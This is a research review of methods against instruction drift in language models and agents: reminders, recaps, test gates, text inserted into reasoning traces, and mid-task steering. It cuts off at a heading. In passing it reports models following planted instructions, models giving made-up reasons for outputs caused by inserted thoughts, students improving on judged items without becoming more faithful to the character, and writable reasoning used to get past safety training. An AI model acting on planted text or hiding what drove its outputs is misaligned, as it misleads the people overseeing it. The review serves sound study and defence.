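The 87% reduction came from reminders that the monitor model wrote anew each time. At each trigger, the model received the character description, the last four messages and a table showing the original score, current score and difference for each of the 18 symptoms. It then wrote two to four sentences telling the student what to express more or less strongly in the current situation. For example, if the student had stopped interrupting people, the monitor could tell it to interrupt at a natural point.

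This method gave the student much more than a repeat of the original instruction. The monitor had access to which items the judges had marked down, and the same judges then scored the student on the same items. The student could therefore improve on the questionnaire without becoming more faithful to the character in any other respect. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this limit and included the condition only as an exploratory addition. They also tested the method only with triggered timing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of specific text from the effects of the extra information and the additional model.

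The objection is weaker when a program can directly check whether the agent followed the rule. For the coding agent, a program can detect that the agent has not run the tests since its last edit. An instruction to run them then improves what the developer wants, not a proxy for it. For rules such as "avoid risky changes", a monitor would again have to rely on a judgement, and the agent might learn from the reminders only how to satisfy the judge.

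### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Users often reveal what they want over several messages, and a system can restate the accumulated requirements each time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions across messages. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay will need to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting.

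Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when models received an instruction one piece at a time than when they received it all at once. Two remedies repeated the pieces. "Recap" added a final message that listed all of them and asked for another answer. "Snowball" repeated all earlier pieces in every message. The scores below are averages over four of the tasks.

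| How the requirements arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of the pieces, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, while the snowball method recovered less than a fifth. But the recap had the advantage of giving the model one more attempt. It is also hard to use in practice, since nobody knows in advance which message will be last.

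GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given the list of requirements in a fresh conversation and 76.6 when given the same list at the end of a long one. Because the list was the same, the remaining 14 points must come from the rest of the conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models commit to an answer before they have all the information and then rely too heavily on it. Restating the requirements leaves those premature answers in the context.

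Restating can do more in systems that look up documents before they answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) retested both remedies in such a system and found that they could recover most, and sometimes all, of the loss. A message containing every requirement makes a better search query than one containing only the latest, so the improvement probably comes partly from better documents and not only from the model's use of its instructions.

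In programming, requirements can also conflict. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 542 small Python tasks, each followed by seven requests for changes, such as adding input checks or a cache. After every turn, they ran the task's original tests to see whether the code still worked as before.

The study tested two countermeasures on two models. One put a summary of all earlier requirements before each new request. The other, a verification gate, ran the tests and rejected new code that passed fewer of them than the previous version. After a rejection, the model received the number of failed tests, its last working code and the current request, and could try once more. The table shows the percentage of tests passed.

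| Method | DeepSeek-V3, turn 1 | DeepSeek-V3, turn 8 | Llama-3.1-8B, turn 1 | Llama-3.1-8B, turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87.6 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 31.6 |
| Summary | 91.2 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 35.8 |
| Gate | 91.1 | 87.9 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| Both | 90.5 | 87.0 | 76.1 | 42.3 |

DeepSeek-V3's score fell from turn 1 by 11.1 points with the summary, 11.8 without it and 3.2 with the gate. The run with the summary finished 4.3 points higher than the run without it, but 3.6 points of that gap were already present at turn 1, before the model had received any summary, because its answers vary between runs.

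The causes of failure explain why the summary helped so little. Four people classified 384 failures across all six models in the study. In 56% of the failures, the new code conflicted with an earlier requirement, for example by adding a check that rejected valid input. Only 21% involved a requirement that the model had forgotten or only partly remembered. A reminder can help with forgetting, but a model reminded of both requirements may still combine them badly.

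The gate had a similar advantage to the behaviour-specific instructions, since it used the same tests that determined the final score. It also restored working code, so the result does not show how much telling the model about its failure helped by itself. This matters little to a developer with good tests, because running them and returning to the last working version is a better use of effort than restating the requirements.

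### Repetition without drift

Repeating a prompt can improve an answer even before any drift. A model computes its internal representation of each token from that token and earlier ones, so its representation of the start of a prompt contains no information from the end. When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the whole first copy in representing every token of the second. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested repetition by sending seven models the same prompt twice in one message.

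When the models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt improved accuracy significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and reduced it in none. On a task that asked for the 25th name in a list, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the improvement came from the content of the second copy. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) had earlier found no effect from repeating only the question.

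The benefit almost vanished when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often begins by repeating the request. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and many current models reason by default, so plain repetition at the start of a task probably adds little now. They did not test repetition across several turns, where it serves a different purpose because the original instruction is further back and other text has come in between.

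Repeated safety instructions also predate most of this research. In 2023, Xie, Yi and colleagues published *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The self-reminders appealed to the model's identity and made jailbreaks less successful. They were meant to help the model resist a hostile message rather than keep following an instruction over a long conversation.

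*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small 2026 study by Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, compared repeated instructions with a single one. The study simulated nine users with unsupported beliefs. Each user had three 12-turn conversations: one with periodic prompts telling the model to stay grounded, one with a safety instruction given once, and one with neither. Judge models scored, from −1 to 4, how far the model had endorsed the user's beliefs.

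The periodic prompts lowered this score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. They differed from the single instruction by only 0.03 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 points in either direction. Repetition had at most a small advantage in these conversations, although 12 turns may have been too few for the single instruction's effect to fade.

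## Writing the constraint into the model's reasoning

Repeating a prompt adds little when a model reasons before it answers, probably because the reasoning often restates the request anyway. A program can ensure that the reasoning includes a rule by writing the rule into the reasoning trace. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) call this Thinking Intervention and tested it on open-weight models in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*.

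### A monitor and a prepared sentence

The basic version needs a list of trigger strings, $\mathcal{S}$, and a prepared sentence, $v$. A monitor program watches the trace as the model writes it. If $x$ is the prompt and $r_{<i}$ is the reasoning before step $i$, the monitor applies this function at every step:

$$\text{intervene}(x, r_{<i}) = \begin{cases} \text{no intervention} & \text{if } r_{<i} \text{ does not end with a string in } \mathcal{S} \\ [r_{<i}, v] & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

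The model generates its next token as usual unless the trace ends in a trigger. In that case, the program adds the sentence $v$ to the trace, and the model continues from there. In the general form of the method, the function can return any text to replace the trace so far, so a program could also delete or rewrite a bad step.

The trigger determines where the sentence appears in the trace. If the trigger is the marker that opens the trace, the sentence comes first. If it is a word like "wait" or "hmm", which models tend to write when they reconsider, the sentence appears in the middle. If it is the marker that closes the trace, the sentence can serve as a last check before the answer, but the program must remove the marker or the sentence will end up in the answer. Wu and colleagues tried all three positions, found the opening most effective and used it for their main tests. The opening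 is also the easiest to implement, because the program can write the sentence before the model starts and doesn't need to monitor the output.

If a user asked for an itinerary without commas, for example, GPT-4o wrote the reminder "Ensure the answer does not use any commas", and a script changed it to "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" for the reasoning trace. In the comparison condition, the version without "I should" went at the end of the user's prompt, so the two conditions differed almost only in position. The first-person wording seems to matter little, since a version that addressed the model as "you" did about as well in a later safety test.

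For the coding agent, the sentence could be "I should run the tests after every edit and leave the config folder alone". It would take up about 20 tokens. Harnesses often drop old reasoning traces, so it would usually be a transient reminder that the harness has to insert again for each reply.

### Compared with a reminder in the prompt

The first test used IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with rules that code can check. Most of the models were distillations of DeepSeek R1, meaning smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose answers followed every rule.

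| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in prompt | Sentence in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 |

The inserted sentence raised scores by 3 to 7 points in the first four models, the ones Wu and colleagues emphasize. Across all six, it raised scores by 5.0 points on average, compared with 3.9 for the reminder in the prompt. So most of the benefit came from restating the rule at all, and putting it in the reasoning added about one point. With 500 prompts, a difference of a point or two in a single model could easily be chance.

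Position mattered more for one model, R1-Qwen-32B, on SEP, a benchmark that plants an unrelated instruction in the material a model has to process. The model should ignore that instruction and do its main task. With a plain prompt, it ignored 34.8% of the planted instructions. A reminder in the prompt raised this to 46.2%, the sentence inserted into the model's reasoning raised it to 50.2%, and the two together raised it to 66.4%. Quality on the main task changed by less than a point.

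The other models did not show the same pattern. QwQ-32B ignored 22.2% of the planted instructions with a plain prompt, 31.4% with the inserted sentence and 36.2% with the reminder. In R1-Qwen-14B the two methods tied at 38.4%. Using both worked best in every model, but even the best result left R1-Qwen-32B obeying a third of the planted instructions, which had not been designed to get past a defence.

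Wu and colleagues explain the gains with attention maps in which later reasoning attends mostly to earlier reasoning and hardly at all to the prompt. A rule in the trace would then have more influence than the same rule in the prompt. This explanation fits the dilution account of drift, but the evidence for it is weak. Attention weights are a poor measure of influence, and only one of the four models showed a large advantage on SEP.

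The technique also works on rules about the reasoning itself. Telling R1-Qwen-14B in its reasoning to solve maths problems "without thinking too much" shortened its traces from 3,281 to 2,494 tokens on average, while accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. Putting the same request in the prompt shortened them to 2,836 tokens.

IFEval, SEP and the maths problems all consist of single requests. An inserted sentence can help a model keep track of a rule over one stretch of reasoning, but these results don't show whether it would still help an agent after a hundred tool calls.

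### Refusing unsafe requests

The largest effects were on safety. XSTest contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The R1-Qwen models answered nearly all the harmless requests but refused fewer than 20% of the harmful ones. When Wu and colleagues began the reasoning trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant," the refusal rate for harmful requests rose by about 40 percentage points. The share of harmless requests answered fell by less than 2 points for the two larger models and by more for the 7B model.

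The prompt had given no rule for that sentence to restate. The sentence works more like the identity reminder that moved Claude Sonnet 5 back to its usual manner, by calling up a general character that training has already associated with refusing. A longer, more detailed safety text increased refusals of harmful requests, but also of harmless ones.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPilot*, reran the method and got much worse results in small models. They also checked whether the inserted text harmed performance on ordinary maths. All figures are percentages, and the third row for each model shows their own method.

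| Model | Opening of the trace | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused | Maths accuracy (MATH 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | none | 100.0 | 45.0 | 89.2 |
| | Thinking Intervention | 34.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| | ThinkPilot | 98.0 | 67.5 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 98.0 | 62.5 | 93.0 |
| | Thinking Intervention | 62.5 | 81.9 | 46.4 |
| | ThinkPilot | 91.5 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | none | 100.0 | 55.0 | 92.0 |
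| | Thinking Intervention | 95.0 | 75.6 | 89.4 |
| | ThinkPilot | 100.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |

With the safety sentence, R1-Qwen-7B refused almost two thirds of the harmless requests, and Qwen3-8B solved half as many maths problems. The two experiments must have differed in some way, because the two plain R1-Qwen models refused 45% and 55% of harmful requests in this one and under 20% in the original. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers from either experiment.

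The direction of the harm is still plausible, because a program that opens every reasoning trace with a safety sentence does so even when the user only asks it to add some numbers.

### Searching for the opening sentence

ThinkPilot's own method finds the opening sentence by trial and error. A language model writes a few candidates, such as "Ok, let's think concisely." The program starts the reasoning trace with each candidate on a set of example tasks, scores the results and keeps the best candidates. A language model then writes new ones by combining several good sentences or by rewriting one to encourage more or less of a certain reasoning behaviour, such as planning ahead or flagging uncertainty. The program tests these in the same way and repeats the cycle until the scores reach a target or it has run the maximum number of rounds.

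The search raised R1-Qwen-32B's score on IFEval from 75.4% to 81.8%, while Qwen3-8B, which started at 85.7%, gained only 0.4 points. The gains were larger on MultiChallenge, which tests conversations with several turns and so is the most relevant of these benchmarks to drift. R1-Qwen-32B's score rose from 25.1% to 48.8% and QwQ-32B's from 35.6% to 47.5%.

*ThinkPilot* also compares its method with Thinking Intervention on IFEval, where the two improved R1-Qwen-32B by similar amounts over their own baselines, 6.4 and 6.7 points respectively. The paper gives a misleading gain of 1.7 points for Thinking Intervention because it takes that method's score from the original experiment (77.1%), where the plain model scored 70.4%, and subtracts the plain model's score from the new one (75.4%).

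A badly chosen opening can lower the score. When the search for QwQ-32B used only behaviours that seldom appeared in the best sentences, the score fell from 35.6% to 30.6%. The method also needs a set of scored examples, which a developer with a fixed task may have, but which nobody has for a rule a user has just typed. The winning sentence may not mention the rule at all, because the search selects sentences by score.

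### Repeating the rule at the end of the reasoning

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, put the rule at the end of the model's reasoning. Their benchmark has 420 maths problems, each with one to three added rules that code can check, such as a word limit, lowercase letters only or an exact closing phrase. Of 23 reasoning models, the best followed all the rules in only 50.7% of its answers.

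Models followed fewer rules when their reasoning traces were longer. Harder problems could have caused both, so Fu and colleagues also lengthened a 1.5B model's traces by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The share of rules it followed fell steadily as they raised the number of extensions from two to eight. They suggest that a long trace puts too much text between the rule and the answer.

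If so, repeating the rule just before the answer should help. They added "Wait" and then the original rule to the end of the trace, and let the model finish.

| Model | All rules followed (%) | Share of rules followed (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 → 21.7 | 36.6 → 42.6 | 31.7 → 22.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 13.6 → 14.5 | 32.3 → 33.1 | 51.9 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 → 59.3 | 62.8 → 68.3 | 70.0 → 63.8 |

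Fu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair only for Qwen3-32B. That model followed all the rules on 65 more problems but solved 26 fewer. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B followed them on four more problems, which could be chance, but solved 92 fewer.

The table doesn't show what share of answers are both correct and compliant, which is what a user wants. If correctness and compliance were independent, that share would rise from 31% to 38% for Qwen3-32B and fall from 7.0% to 4.4% for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. These are rough estimates because the two are not quite independent, but they suggest that late repetition is worth using only in a model that already follows rules fairly well.

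The cause of the loss is also unclear. The comparison has no version with "Wait" alone, and that word may lead a model to reconsider a correct solution. The rules themselves can also make problems harder. The 1.5B model solved 52.9% of the problems without added rules and 31.7% with the rules stated once.

### Which rules reasoning helps

Reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions, depending on the rule. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights and prompts the same. Reasoning lowered the overall score by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

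With reasoning, compliance rose 5.3 points for rules that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, such as a word count or a set number of placeholders. It fell 8.5 points for rules about exact form, such as no commas, lowercase only or a fixed closing phrase. Part of the drop came from longer answers, which offer more chances to break a rule. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the drop was about 2 points.

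Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in Qwen3 is partly a product of the sorting. Four Hunyuan models, whose results were not used in the sorting, provide better evidence. With reasoning, all four improved on the counting rules by 11 to 20 points and got worse on the exact-form rules by 5 to 10.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that asking models to reason step by step lowered IFEval scores in 13 of 14 models, with Llama-3-8B falling from 75.2% to 59.0%. The models tended to focus on content and miss simple mechanical rules, or to break one by adding a helpful explanation. But reasoning made them better at wrapping an answer in quotation marks, one of the exact-form rules on which Qwen3 got worse. The choice of models may explain the difference, since most of those in *When Thinking Fails* reasoned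 only because the prompt told them to. The difference is still a reason not to treat the two groups of rules as fixed.

In *When Thinking Fails*, having models review and correct their reasoning and a candidate answer repaired much of this damage on IFEval. Compared with reasoning alone, it raised the scores of 10 of 13 models and took Qwen2.5-7B from 57.7% to 74.3%. On a second benchmark, which has nested and conditional instructions, it lowered most models' scores.

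### Early for refusals, late for format

Wu and colleagues tested the sentence's position for refusals, and it worked less well in the middle or at the end of the trace than at the start. Fu and colleagues tested rules about the form of an answer, but only at the end. Neither group reports testing the same format rule at both ends of the trace, so the apparent difference between the two kinds of rule is a reasonable hypothesis, not an established result.

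Whether to refuse is a single decision that the rest of the reasoning depends on. Once a model has written a thousand tokens planning how to answer a harmful request, a sentence about being respectful has to reverse the whole plan. Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that reasoning gets harder to redirect the longer it has gone in a wrong direction.

A ban on commas works differently, because the model reasons before it writes the answer and can then break the ban at any token. Noticing the rule early is not enough. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), a model planning a poem noted in its reasoning that it needed a title, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas, but failed to carry these requirements over into the poem. More generally, Senthil Kumar found that the part of a trace most relevant to the rule fell in the first third of the trace in about half of cases, and that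 how relevant it was had almost no correlation with whether the answer complied (0.02 for counting rules and −0.05 for exact-form rules).

An early reminder of a format rule may therefore repeat what the model has already noted, while a late one puts the rule right next to the answer. But the gains on IFEval came from early insertion, and many of its rules concern format. If the distance between reminder and answer matters, early insertion should work well in short traces and lose its effect as traces get longer. Inserting the same rules at the start, at the end and at both, in traces of different lengths, would test this.

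For the coding agent, the ban on touching the config folder resembles a refusal, so the reminder should come at the start of the trace, before the agent plans a fix that edits a file there. The rule about tests applies only after an edit, so a reminder at the start may come too early.

### Thoughts the model would not have written

A reminder repeats something the user wanted anyway, so to find out how much control inserted text has over a model, researchers have to insert something the model would not have written. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, which was Einstein for the list of scientists.

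The inserted thought was an instruction to leave that item out, with a reason. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme, with the model declaring that it hated humans. The table shows how often the item still appeared in 100 answers per request.

| Model | No insertion | Mild reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
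| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

Models do act on inserted thoughts, even absurd ones. DeepSeek-R1 followed them least often, and oddly it followed the mild reasons less often than the extreme ones. But leaving Einstein off a list is easy, and such a list has no correct answer that would require including him. An inserted sentence would probably have less effect when it conflicts with the task, as "run the tests first" does for an agent that is about to finish.

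When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models mentioned the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases if it was extreme and 14% to 71% if it was mild, depending on the model. Otherwise they made up another explanation, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. In a small comparison, the model said that the user wanted the item excluded when the hint was in the user's prompt, and wrote "I should avoid" the item only when the hint was in the trace.

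Similar behaviour occurs without inserted text. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers changed the internal numbers of six reasoning models to suggest a different topic from the one in the prompt, and the models' output defended the false belief about what the user had asked for.

After an insertion, the trace contains a sentence that the model did not write, and asking the model may not reveal this. A harness that inserts text should therefore record each insertion. Otherwise, someone using the trace to check on the agent may read "I should run the tests" and conclude that the agent remembered the rule by itself.

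### Who can insert text into the reasoning

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write into its reasoning trace. They can put a sentence at the start simply by beginning the model's turn with that text already in it, but inserting one later requires software that can stop generation at a trigger and resume it.

This technique is harder to use on closed models. In 2025, Wu and colleagues wrote that most providers did not support changes to the internal reasoning, and warned that allowing them could help attackers get around safety training. The experiments with Einstein show why, since a customer who can write a model's reasoning can also write harmful reasoning. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their 2026 tests because the reasoning tokens were not publicly accessible. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from open-weight models, many of them small and from 2025.

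A developer who uses a closed model can still prompt it to begin its reasoning by restating the rules, but the model may not do so. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues tested whether reasoning models follow instructions about the reasoning itself, such as its language or length, and found that gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 all had trouble with this.

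## Interrupting reasoning that is under way

A sentence at the start of a reasoning trace can contain only what someone knew before the model began. While the model is reasoning, the user may run out of time, notice a mistake in the request or think of another requirement. The user or a program can then interrupt to tell the model to answer now or keep thinking, to change the task, or to add a constraint.

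### Stop, append, resume

All three interruptions work the same way technically. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, a different group from the one behind Thinking Intervention, describe the process as two calls to a model $M$. The first call takes the request $q$ and stops when the model has written a fraction $X$ of its reasoning. A program then appends the interruption $i$, and the second call continues from there:

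$$M(q) \mapsto r_{:X} \qquad\qquad M(q, r_{:X}, i) \mapsto (r'_{X:}, a')$$

Here $r_{:X}$ is the partial trace, $r'_{X:}$ is the rest of the reasoning and $a'$ is the answer. If $i$ is the marker that closes the trace, the model has to answer. If $i$ is a word like "Wait", the model continues reasoning, and if it is a message, the model gets new information. In each case the whole partial trace stays in the context.

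### Budget forcing and the word "Wait"

Fu and colleagues lengthened reasoning traces by appending "Wait", a method that comes from *s1* by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025). Muennighoff's team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then used *budget forcing* to control how long it reasoned. When a trace reached a set limit, a program appended the marker that ends the reasoning, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". To lengthen a trace, the program blocked that marker and appended "Wait" instead. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" was appended, it reread the question and counted three.

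On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, budget forcing raised accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems solved. The gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Later work has mostly found that cutting reasoning short is more dependable than prolonging it. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes the rise in accuracy with reasoning length in *s1* mainly to the forced early stops. Stopping a model early lowers its accuracy, so a graph from short traces to full ones slopes upward even if nothing improves on the model's normal performance. With repeated "Wait"s, the s1 model's accuracy rose at the fourth and fell at the fifth.

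Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested both cutting reasoning short and prolonging it on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the model almost always reached the limit before it answered, and forcing an answer raised its accuracy by 56.2 points on a science benchmark and 8.9 points on AIME. A version trained under the same limit had learned to reason briefly, and when given 64,000 tokens it scored about 30 points below the original model on AIME. Appending "Wait" up to four times made this version write some 2,600 more tokens but did not raise its AIME score.

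Appending "Wait" helps models much more when they are not already reasoning. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models correct errors in their own output. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B scored 4.5% without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. With reasoning switched on, it scored 89.4%. The word apparently triggers checking that reasoning models already do, which would explain why they gain little from it.

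More thinking can also do harm. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that continued reasoning overturned an earlier correct answer in up to 20.59% of cases. If the model has misunderstood the task, or the user has described it wrongly, inserting "Wait" to prolong the reasoning adds no information that would correct the mistake.

### Telling a model to hurry

Wu and colleagues tested interruptions on maths problems, from school level (GSM8K) to AIME, and on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They recorded each model's full reasoning trace, cut it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, and resumed from the cut with an interruption added. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral-Small-1.2.

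When Wu and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning and demanded an answer, accuracy was generally higher the later they did so. But the models often kept reasoning in the answer, a behavior the researchers call *reasoning leakage*. After early cuts on hard problems, answers could be ten times their usual length. One program consisted largely of comments in which the model went back and forth about its method. When Qwen3-1.7B had to state immediately how old a girl in a word problem was, it wrote 12, then worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 24.

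A softer request, which asked models to answer faster but let them finish thinking, caused a different failure. On hard problems, models sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this *panic* and define it as ending the reasoning trace after using less than 1% of the remaining context. In gpt-oss-20b, it happened in 30.5% of AIME runs interrupted at the 30% point and in 4.6% of those interrupted at 90%. In one run, the model had already counted 115 winning lottery draws, one of which won the grand prize, so the answer was 1/115. After being told to answer faster, it wrote 1/105. The larger gpt-oss-120b panicked more often than gpt-oss-20b.

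### Changing the task partway through

To test how models handle corrections, Wu and colleagues altered each problem to change its answer, then interrupted the model's reasoning with an update that restored the original problem. In one programming problem, a jury scored bands from 0 to $y$, and the update changed the minimum score to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late in the reasoning, even though the system prompt told the models to expect and use updates.

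In many of the failures, the model's reasoning expressed doubt about the update and continued with the old version of the problem. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% point to this *self-doubt*, although gpt-oss showed little of it. But *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' reasoning partway through and found that expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", were central to their recovery. A model that has learned to treat odd text in its own reasoning as suspect may well treat a genuine correction there the same way.

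Wu and colleagues got much better results by following the update with a few first-person sentences in which the model claimed to have confirmed that it came from the user, though it had not. This removed the loss on the easier maths problems and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Sending the update as a new user message, without those sentences, also worked better than inserting the update alone in the trace. Part of the 60% loss was therefore probably due to where the text appeared rather than how late it came. Lateness still mattered, because accuracy generally declined with later updates even with the added sentences.

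Continuing usually took less reasoning than starting again. If a user interrupts 90% of the way through and the model starts over, it generates about 190% of one full trace in total. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20b with the added sentences never needed more than 110%, and its accuracy did not depend on when the update came.

These experiments cover single problems, each with one clear, useful update. To include a closed model, Wu and colleagues had to switch off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and have it write out its reasoning in the answer instead. All three failures appeared again there.

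### Interrupting an agent

A user may interrupt an agent after it has opened pages and filled in forms. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as finding a route or managing an online shop. By default, the user's message came after the agent had taken 60% of the actions it would have taken without the message. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition.

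Claude Opus 4.5 completed just over half the tasks when the message corrected a mistake, and almost none without the correction. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message. But the experiment had no runs in which the agent received the right request from the start, so it cannot separate the remaining failures caused by the interruption from those caused by the difficulty of the tasks.

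The effect of timing depended on the model. Opus succeeded on 47.3% of tasks when the message came at the 20% point and 57.0% when it came at 80%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47.3% to 42.4%. Sonnet's drop was eight tasks and could be chance. Much of an agent's early work, such as finding the right page, stays useful after the request changes, whereas one changed number in a maths problem can invalidate every later line. This difference may explain why Opus did better with later messages, which looks like the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found.

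In one of the failures, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user asked it to start from a place called Randyland. The agent reported times for the wrong route. It can acknowledge such a message and still leave the old starting point in the "From" field. *EchoChain* (2026), a test of spoken interruptions, has a similar case in which an assistant acknowledges that the user is avoiding caffeine and then recommends a caffeinated drink. In another case, the assistant answers the interruption but never finishes the original request.

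### How current products deliver a message

Developers usually call this kind of interruption *steering*. The documentation for the products below doesn't describe any of them inserting text in the middle of a reasoning trace, as Wu and colleagues did. Most wait for a break in generation before adding text.

OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* guide describes how to send a message to a GPT-6 model while it is working; earlier models do not support this. The server queues the message until the model finishes its current piece of output and any tool already running on OpenAI's side finishes, then starts a new response that includes the message. If the model has asked the developer's own program to run a tool, the message waits for that result too. Steering doesn't undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have started.

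GitHub's development kit for its Copilot agent offers two modes for messages sent while the agent is working. A steering message enters the conversation as a new user message before the next call to the model, after any tool call the agent has already committed to. A queued message waits until the agent has finished its turn, and this is the default. If a steering message arrives too late for the current turn, it moves to the queue. Kiro's *Queue steering* page describes the same choice for another coding agent, but there steering is the default and the message is delivered at the next "safe point".

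According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode* page, pressing Esc in Claude Code stops the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far. Pressing it twice lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point.

If Copilot's coding agent is about to edit a file in the config folder, a steering message such as "leave that folder alone" may arrive just after the agent has committed to the edit. The edit then goes ahead before the model reads the message. To prevent an action, the user needs to stop the agent, because steering is better suited to changing what it does next.

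*Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) avoids the pause by changing how a model stores its attention computations, so that the model can take in new information while it goes on thinking. This requires no extra training.

### Why late corrections are hard

An interruption can supply information that nobody had when the task began. For example, a user may discover only by watching the agent that it is fixing the wrong login page. A reminder written at the start can repeat a known instruction, such as "run the tests after every edit", but it cannot include that correction. An interruption can also address a particular error as soon as it appears.

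By then, however, the model has drawn conclusions from the old assumption, and they remain in the context. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) isolated this effect in agents that store facts and conclusions in a memory. Accuracy on later questions was 90.7% when a false fact was corrected but a conclusion drawn from it was kept, and 99.6% when the conclusion was removed as well. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from the conclusion's content. The longer the correction was delayed, the more conclusions the agent had drawn from the error.

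A model can reason correctly about new information and still not update its answer. In *LiveGeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 planned a 50-minute trip with a 56-minute limit. It then found a traffic alert that added 12 minutes, included the delay in its calculation and wrote that the trip could no longer finish in time. But its decision field still listed the trip as feasible.

A correction therefore works better if it also covers what followed from the mistake. If the user says only "The bug is in the password check, not the session code", the agent's edits to the session code stay in place, and its plan may still depend on them. The user can add "undo your changes to the session code and make a new plan", or rewind to before the mistake and give the correction there. For a large change of direction, GitHub suggests abandoning the turn and starting again, which uses more tokens but leaves no old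 conclusions in the agent's context.

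## Inserting reminders into agent loops

The harness can insert a reminder at any time because every tool call passes through it, whereas a user can interrupt an agent only while watching it. Bui describes in detail how OpenDev inserts these reminders.

### OpenDev's event detectors

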